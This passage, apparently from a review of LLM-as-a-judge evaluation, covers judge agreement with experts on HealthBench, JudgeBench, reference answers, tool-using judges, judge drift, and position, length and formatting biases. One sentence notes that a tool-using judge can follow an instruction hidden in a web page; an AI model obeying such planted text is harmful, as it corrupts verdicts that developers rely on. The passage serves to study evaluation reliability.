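The evidence on whether models can write rubrics is mixed. Starace and colleagues found in early 2025 that models could not write reliable ones. In the Japanese study, physicians left 82% of GPT-5.5's substantive changes as they were. Hisada and colleagues also observe that GPT-5.5 mostly added detail, while physicians did the restructuring and changed the weights. This is weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 can do, because its instructions barred it from splitting, merging or deleting criteria or changing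 their points.

If a rubric contains mistakes, a judge can apply it exactly as written, agree with every physician about whether a reply meets its criteria, and still produce a bad score. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducts 8 points for sensible advice about what to do as an ambulance arrives. In another case, the rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose of an antidepressant, but deducts 10 for recommending the same thing without consulting the psychiatrist.

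A case about chest pain shows how large the effect can be. The conversation came from Brazil, and a direct translation of its rubric required replies to give a Brazilian emergency number. The judge correctly found that none of 54 replies to the Japanese version of the question met that criterion. It also correctly found that 48 of the same 54 replies met the criterion in the physicians' version, which required Japan's number, 119.

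### Hard and disputed items

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the grader had the most trouble where the physicians did. Both scored above 0.95 when judging whether a reply had done a clinical calculation correctly. The grader scored 0.85 and the physicians 0.80 when judging whether it had applied the medical evidence properly to the patient. The grader scored lower than the physicians only on dangerous errors, at 0.91 against 0.93. That difference is well within the margin of error, but dangerous errors are the ones a medical grader most needs to catch.

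The judge's scores on PaperBench have a similar spread. It scored 0.94 at judging whether a replication's results matched the paper, which often involves comparing numbers, and 0.72 at judging whether the code correctly implemented a method. Without a figure for agreement between experts, it's unclear whether they would also find the code hard to judge.

How much experts agree also depends on which model's answers they are grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians that had each made 82,500 verdicts on replies by 11 models. Agreement was poor in 5 to 7% of cases for the three models on which the groups agreed most, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In GDPval, too, professionals agreed less about the work of more capable models, which is harder to tell from a human's. Experts' agreement on weak models therefore overstates how much they agree on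 strong ones.

Physicians disagreed more often when a HealthBench conversation was unclear or lacked information (28% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain or the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself (13% each). Clearer questions might therefore resolve more disagreements than a better judge would, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas leave open how well judges do on the cases that physicians dispute. This is hard to measure with HealthBench, because when two physicians disagree, there is no majority verdict to compare the judge with. Measuring it would take more physicians for each case, or a panel that discusses the disputed ones.

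### Single verdicts and rankings

A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank models well, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of questions. DeepSeek v4-Pro's ranking of the six answers to a single EuroExec question often differed from an expert's. But averaged over all the questions, its scores put the six models in the same order as the experts' scores did, for both the general qualities and the checklist.

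A stable ranking doesn't show that the verdicts behind it are right. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies with the translated criteria and then with the physicians' adapted ones, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they graded unchanged criteria a second time. Yet the two versions of the benchmark ranked 18 models similarly (tau of 0.82), and the top two and bottom three kept their places. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem with the emergency number.

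A judge can rank models correctly and still get the size of the differences between them wrong. The EuroExec experts' average scores for the general qualities ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, while the judge's ran from 2.72 to 4.54, a range about two thirds wider. On the checklist, the judge was stricter than the experts with every model, by about 1 percentage point for Fable 5 and 11 for Mistral Large. Its bias therefore changed with the quality of the answers, whereas blaming a growing gap between two evaluators on the weaker one assumes that bias doesn't change with quality. If a model improved from Mistral Large's level to Fable 5's during training, this judge would overstate the gain. Its scores would still correctly show when quality stopped rising, provided its bias depended only on quality and not on style.

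Changing the judge can also shift the scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to score gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemma-4-31B's score was 6.9 points higher on the whole of HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses the general criteria. No single correction would make the two judges' scores match, so they can't be compared directly, even though both judges agree with physicians about equally well.

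## Whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones

An answer key can settle an exam question, and a set of tests can check code, without a panel of experts. A judge that disagrees with the key or the tests is almost always wrong, so these tasks measure its accuracy more directly than ratings can.

### How JudgeBench works

If a test pairs answers from two different models, a judge can often pick the better model's answer by its style without checking the content. To prevent this, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) took both answers in each *JudgeBench* pair from the same model, GPT-4o. They asked it many hard questions several times each, marked its answers with an answer key or a test program, and dropped every question it got right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98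 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

One question gives the output power of a noisy communication channel and asks how much information the channel can carry. The right answer subtracts the noise power before applying the standard formula and gets 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses the output power directly in the same formula and gets 0.79 bits. The two answers look much alike, so the judge has to notice that the question gives the output power rather than the signal power.

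Each judge sees every pair in both orders and normally gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o judged these pairs badly but did much better than chance. Tan and colleagues conclude that it was barely better than chance because they put random guessing at 50%, which is too high.

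The scoring rule also affects one of the more hopeful results. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% as a judge, which suggested that a small model with the right training could check a stronger one. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its result, and guessing does earn 50%. If the ordinary Llama guessed independently in each order whenever it didn't know, its 41% means it picked the right answer about 61% of the time in a single order. The rule could therefore explain nearly all of the difference.

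Early judges also did poorly because the pairs come from questions that GPT-4o gets right only some of the time. When Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest.

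### Results in 2026

Norman and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa varied much more between judges on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench it ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for one verdict per pair, so their figures aren't comparable with the original JudgeBench scores. But GPT-4o reached only 0.309 under the same procedure, which shows that judges have improved greatly since 2024.

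Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher agreement rate than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, probably because, as on MT-Bench, the agreement rate and kappa cover different pairs.

Price was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both cost $2.50 per million input tokens, but GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.606, twice GPT-4o's. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored higher than both, at 0.687, and cost $0.15 per million.

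These results mainly show that a strong judge can catch a weaker model's mistakes. The weaker model, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and the best judges here are nearly two years newer. This is encouraging for developers who want a frontier model to check the training of a small one. The results provide less evidence that a judge can assess another frontier model, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble judging its own answers suggests. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer models' training data.

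Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check, because no answer key covers every valid argument. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.855 on pass-or-fail verdicts for 200 proofs, getting about one in seven wrong. gpt-oss-120B did no worse on these verdicts at about a hundredth of the price. Opus was better at finer grading, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper judges.

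### Wrong answers that judges accept

A JudgeBench judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right. In many real uses, a judge sees a single answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues studied this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The labels depended little on taste, since feedback counted as invalid if it suggested an incorrect change or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

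Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Strictness can also make a judge's score far too low. The largest error by any single judge was an estimate that 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus was valid, when the experts put the share at 92.8%.

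An agreement rate hides this leniency. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, and the judge accepts 96% of the correct ones and catches 25% of the wrong ones. It is right about 768 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so its agreement rate is 81.8%. It accepts 918 answers in total, which gives:

pₑ = 0.8 × 0.918 + 0.2 × 0.082 ≈ 0.751

κ = (0.818 − 0.751) / (1 − 0.751) ≈ 0.27

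Marking everything right would give 80% accuracy here. In the Singapore data, where about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, it would give about 92.5%, slightly more than this judge would get.

Leniency also makes progress harder to see. If a model in training improved from 50% correct to 80%, the same judge would mark about 86% of its answers correct at first and 92% later, because the judge bias would shrink from 36 points to 12. A researcher who used this judge as the reference evaluator might wrongly conclude from the small rise that the reward model had failed.

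Adding judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all fourteen caught 19% of the invalid feedback. If each judge caught 25% and their errors were independent, a majority would catch about 4%, so the judges seem to miss many of the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid, which caught 31% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They tested only one task, and their judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well be less lenient.

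### Questions that the judge can't answer

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given a wrong answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions that finance professionals wrote, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting 15 reference answers that GPT-4 had written. Six models answered the questions, and five of them also served as judges. Annotators marked each answer right or wrong three times, with the finance professionals marking the finance answers.

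The researchers sorted each judge's verdicts by whether it had answered the question correctly itself. These are GPT-4o's kappas for choosing between a right and a wrong answer:

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

On questions that GPT-4o can't answer, a correct reference raises its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83. Wrong answers to these questions might also be harder to spot, but only the reference changes within each row, so GPT-4o mainly lacked the right answer. The other four judges showed the same pattern, and Krumdick and colleagues found that a small judge with a correct reference could do better than GPT-4o without one. Judges were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

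Giving a judge a wrong reference answer can be worse than giving it none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference. It fell to 0.21 when the reference contained a deliberate error, but a reference from an unrelated question did not lower it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human-written ones. A developer can therefore save effort by having a model draft the references, provided someone checks them.

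A judge also has to follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often graded from their prior knowledge instead. This is a fault when the judge's job is to apply the reference, but it can help when the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge reject a false reference and grade the answer correctly. Because the swapped references were false, the experiment doesn't show how often judges would reject a true one. GPT-4o's 0.83 suggests that it mostly accepted correct references, even on questions it had answered incorrectly.

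### Documents that the judge needs to see

A judge needs to see the source document to evaluate an answer that is meant to be based on it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

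On a collection of claims with their source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, and 0.5 is chance. Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text.

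A reference answer isn't always a good substitute for the source. It helped the judge on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, no better than with neither the reference nor the article. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit, probably because the judge marked down good summaries that included different facts from the reference.

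### Checking without solving

One reply to Krumdick and colleagues is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number may take a computer years, but anyone with a calculator can check the factors by multiplying them. If most tasks were like this, a judge could check answers from models that are better at the task than it is.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answers. Overall, the two abilities were close: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. (For GPT-4o some of the closeness comes from the design, which removed questions that it always or never got right.)

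The results differed by subject, however. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the questions and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. In programming, it solved 74% and judged 60% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% and judged 64% correctly. A faulty step in a calculation is visible in the text, whereas a program can look correct and fail only on an unusual input. The argument that checking is easier than solving probably holds where the judge can see the error in the text or run a test that exposes it.

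### Judges that run code or look things up

Agentic judges are designed to expose such errors. You et al. count a judge as agentic only if it performs at least one real check, such as running a test or reassessing another judge's reasons, and uses the result. Asking the same judge for a score several times and averaging doesn't count. Code execution and search were the most common tools among 34 judges they examined. AgentV-RL breaks a solution into small claims and checks them with the help of Python, while CodeVisionary runs the submitted program and inspects its interface.

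Agentic judges show no general advantage in the survey's JudgeBench scores. The best of the five, TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that can run code, scored 66.7%, and the other four scored between 45% and 52%. RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without tools, scored 67.7% and was also slightly ahead of TIR-Judge on programming. TIR-Judge was clearly ahead on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors when the style varies. It scored 83.7% there, compared with 73.9% for the best judge without tools.

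This is weak evidence against tools, because the judges are all small and built on different models. Fixed pairs of answers also give a judge little to investigate. The case for tools is strongest when a judge can't tell from the text alone whether an answer is right. For example, if an agent reports that it has corrected a customer's record, even a judge that reasons well has to check the database to know whether the agent did.

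Tools can introduce errors of their own. A search can return poor evidence, and the judge can misread a test result or follow an instruction hidden in a web page. You and colleagues warn that the verdict may then look well supported when it isn't. Even a correct test result covers only the inputs the judge tried.

### When the judged model is newer than the judge

Developers often keep a judge for months while the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects fine-tuned judges, which are models trained further on example verdicts. They split nine answer-writing models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each pair of answers contained one right and one wrong answer from the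 same model.

They trained three judge models, each with three methods: imitating correct verdicts, learning to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and both together. One set of judges learned from the weaker group's answers and another from the stronger group's. Singh and colleagues then tested both sets on answers from both groups, mostly to questions that the judges hadn't seen in training. These are the results for the nine combinations on the mathematics problems:

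| What changed | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on weaker models' answers moves to stronger models' answers | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| Retraining on stronger models' answers, tested on those models | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| The same retraining, tested on weaker models' answers | −3.3 to +2.1 |

The loss in the first row probably arose because the old judges had learned what mistakes looked like in the answers they trained on. It seems unlikely that the stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, because in eight of the nine combinations the retrained judges did better on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers. Retraining largely fixed the loss and did little damage on older answers, so a developer can usually replace the old judge with the new one. Training the old judge further on newer answers also narrowed the loss, to between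 0.4 and 2.9 points for the three judges tested.

Fine-tuned judges have more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a judge scored 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on questions it hadn't seen in training than on new answers to questions it had seen. The largest of the three judge models lost the most with each training method. A fine-tuned judge that does well on its developer's own questions may therefore do worse on a new benchmark, even if it grades the same models.

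Singh and colleagues used judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the size of these losses may not carry over to a frontier model that a developer only prompts. But newer models will also be able to answer some questions that a frontier judge can't, and when a judge is weaker than the model it judges, there is a statistical limit to how much human labelling it can save. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies this problem in current judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The judges read the record of an agent's attempt at a software or customer-service task and decide whether it succeeded. According to the study, the judges' error depends on the agent's version. If so, part of an apparent improvement from one version to the next may come from the judge's errors.

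## Experiments that change only order, length or format

A judge's error may vary with an agent's version partly because versions differ in writing style. If a newer version uses more headings and longer explanations, a judge may reward those whether or not the answers have improved. Ordinary comparisons can't separate style from quality, because longer and tidier answers are often better. Researchers therefore keep an answer's content the same, change one surface feature and count how often the verdict changes. They don't need ground-truth labels for this, since any change in the verdict is a sign of error.

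### What swapping two answers measures

Order is the easiest feature to test, because a researcher can swap two answers without rewriting a word. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers both ways round, which makes 200 judgments. In 70 pairs the same answer wins both times, so the first position gets one win from each. In the other 30, whichever answer comes first wins, so the first position gets two wins from each. Its share of all the wins is:

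(70 + 60) / 200 = 65%

If a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and in 30 pairs it picks the answer shown first both times, its flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, is 30%. If its verdicts on the other 70 pairs don't change, the first position wins 65% of all judgments. The judge's tilt, the distance between that share and an even 50%, is then 15 points. A judge can also have a high flip rate and no tilt. If it picked the answer shown first both times in 15 of the 30 pairs and the answer shown second both times in the other 15, each position would win half the judgments, but the flip rate would still be 30%.

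Judging every pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage an answer gets from its position. If the verdict changes with the order in 30 of 100 pairs, each of those pairs counts as half a win for each model, which pulls the overall result towards a draw. A model that wins 50 of the other 70 pairs has a win rate of 71% on those pairs but 65% on all 100. A judge whose verdicts changed with the order more often would make the same two models look even closer.

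### Order effects in earlier judges

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023 and found that most of their judges favoured the first answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to compare how ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, answered 80 questions. It showed that the order of the answers could change which model was judged better. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, so no single correction would suit both.

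Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They collected over 150,000 judgments on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. They repeated some judgments three times without changing the order of the answers, and the capable judges mostly gave the same verdict again, so chance couldn't explain the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. The same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. Position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt.

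A simple model shows why swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict more often when the judge rates them about equally. Let d be how much better the judge rates answer X than answer Y, and p the bonus it gives to whichever answer comes first. X wins if d + p is above zero when X comes first, and if d − p is above zero when Y comes first. The two verdicts differ only when d lies between −p and p. A judge's flip rate therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the size of its bonus.

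Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap in a way that builds in part of this result. They compared each model with a fixed baseline and calculated the gap from the judge's own verdicts, with ties and flipped pairs counting as half a win. For n pairs, W steady wins and L steady losses, their formula reduces to:

gap = |W − L| / 2n

Flipped pairs count toward neither W nor L, so a judge that flips often will produce a small gap even if the answers are very different. If it flips on 60% of pairs, the gap can't exceed 0.2, on a scale that runs to 0.5.

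JudgeBench provides a better test, because both answers in each pair come from the same model. Across 17 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench. A judge that can find the mistake in one answer can probably choose easily between two answers that Llama can barely tell apart.

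### The 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues also measured the tilt of all 21 judges on MT-Bench. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These are results for six of the judges with both kinds of measurement:

| Judge | Tilt, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
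| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

The flip rates are safer to compare than the tilts, which ties have probably distorted. If every verdict names a winner, the tilt can be at most half the flip rate, as in the worked example. Nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit, and Qwen 3 8B's tilt is larger than its whole flip rate. If a tie counts as a judgment that the first answer didn't win, an unbiased judge that calls a tie in 20% of its judgments picks the first answer in 40% of them and gets a tilt of 0.10. Frequent ties could also cancel out a real preference for the first answer, so even Gemini 2.5 Pro's tilt of 0.002 doesn't prove that it ignores order.

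The last column shows each judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs of the same prompt, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable of the 17 judges and flips the most on MT-Bench, so it comes closest to the judge that always picks the first answer and never contradicts itself. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most likely output each time, so an identical prompt nearly always produces the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is biased.

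Taking a majority vote over repeated runs does little about order effects. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with a single verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five. Repeated runs still help distinguish order effects from chance when a verdict flips after the answers are swapped. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 flips nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B but is much less repeatable, so some of its flips are probably random.

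### Adjusting win rates for length

Verbosity bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually says more. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, asks a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts that win rate with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

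P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first term, θ, is the model's general strength compared with the baseline. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight that length has in this model's comparisons. The function tanh levels off, so a huge difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for the question's difficulty, γ, and how much that difficulty affects this model, ψ.

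After the regression estimates these numbers, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its longer answers add 0.6 to the sum on every question. Without the difficulty term, its raw win rate is σ(0.6), or about 65%, and its adjusted win rate is 50%.

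Adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for answer length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Proprietary models generally moved up the ranking because their answers were often shorter. If the improvement is real, the judge probably gave length more weight than Chatbot Arena's visitors did.

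The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit they deserve.

### Why two studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues (2026) found almost no verbosity bias. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Shi and colleagues'), found strong preferences in some of the same models.

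Soumik used 50 questions with two answers each, one a version of the other that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded without adding new facts. The answers averaged 64 and 178 words. Since the content was meant to be equal, an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. All five of Soumik's judges are also in the other study:

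| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer text (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The judges rank quite differently in the two columns. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five and is the only one with a noticeable preference for concise text.

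The correlation comes from ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in quality as well as length. As with order, a small bonus for length changes the verdict only when two answers are close in quality, so its effect can be hard to detect among pairs decided by quality. Soumik's pairs are all meant to be close, so even a small bonus can decide most of them. His score is therefore a better measure of whether a judge has the bias, but it exaggerates how often the bias would change verdicts in a benchmark where some answers are clearly better than others.

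This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a correlation so near zero is surprising. Strong chat models tend to write fuller answers than weak ones, so even an unbiased judge should choose the longer answer somewhat more often. Pooling the two orders is one possible cause. If the verdict changed sign after a swap but the length difference didn't, the two halves of the data would cancel out. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result covers only one prompt and one measure. The result is weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared.

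Soumik used 50 pairs, so the margin of error on each score can be as large as 0.28. The preferences of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still clear, but Claude Sonnet 4's preference for concise text could be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by their real length, but the longer text in them was the original answer, without any filler.

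A second test shows that the judges respond to more than word count. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version of each was also the more complete one. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so a judge can detect missing content and still give credit for filler.

### Markdown, lists and blank lines

Soumik found an even larger effect for markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge compared markdown and plain-prose versions of the same answer, in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

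Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some of this preference might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. There were only two human raters, one of them the researcher, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But people with a strong preference for markdown would have agreed more often, so most of the four judges' preference looks like bias.

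The preference for markdown was strongest where markdown is most useful. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every mathematics answer but had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o leaned towards markdown in factual answers (+0.40) and towards prose in creative writing (−0.45), a difference that its overall score of +0.10 mostly hides.

That cancellation may explain why another study found GPT-4o's verdicts easy to change. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, examines answers on which people and the model judge disagree to find features that might explain the difference. It then takes cases where the two agree, rewrites an answer to add one of those features, and counts how often the judge's choice changes. Turning answers into comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's, according to EconoTimes'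 *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Changing the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

A reversal rate counts changes in both directions, while Soumik's score subtracts one direction from the other. Any rewrite may also change the content slightly, but turning answers into narrative reversed only 7.9% of verdicts on average, so rewriting itself probably accounts for little of the 28.6%.

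Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe software from the research organisation RAND that runs such tests automatically. Its layout tests change no words at all, only blank lines, spacing and indentation. The researchers tried it on four judges with about ten examples from each benchmark. Persuade consists of school essays that the judge grades from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS ask whether a reply is harmful or helps with misuse. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one:

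| Change to the text | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an identical copy) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |

The first row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting do more damage than changes in wording. On Persuade, the judges did as badly on identical copies as on copies with a new layout, so the layout can't have caused most of the errors. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion, and a gap of 6 to 18 points is weak evidence with so few examples. The scores also include mistakes that the judge would have made on the original text. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original would have isolated the effect of the change.

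### Fixes with measured effects

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs. The swap method judges each pair in both orders and calls a tie if the verdicts disagree. The reasoning method asks the judge to analyse the answers step by step before choosing. The combined method adds a scoring rubric and uses all three together. These are the agreement rates with the human labels, in per cent:

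| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
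| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

Swapping slightly raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar. Soumik's explanation is that swapping throws away correct verdicts on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. It does, but many of those verdicts were correct by luck, so the lower scores don't show that the judges became worse at telling the answers apart. If a judge's verdict flips with the order on 30 of 100 pairs with a known winner, it gets about 15 of those 30 right when it sees only one order. Swapping turns all 30 into ties, which count as wrong on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, a tie can be correct, because 24% of the human labels are ties.

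Averaging the two orders doesn't have to produce ties, but it helps only if the judge leans towards the better answer once the order effect is gone. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares raw and order-averaged accuracy for 50 judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging raised accuracy on seven of them, from 62.6% to 69.7% on MT-Bench for example, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on LLMBar. The judges were already below chance on LLMBar, probably because its attractive wrong answers misled them, and removing the order effect made that error clearer.

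Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4 on LLMBar and cut its preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49, but it raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. None of Soumik's methods reduced verbosity bias in every judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges that wrote no reasoning had fewer extreme differences between the two orders. A developer who adds reasoning to a judge's prompt should test each bias again.

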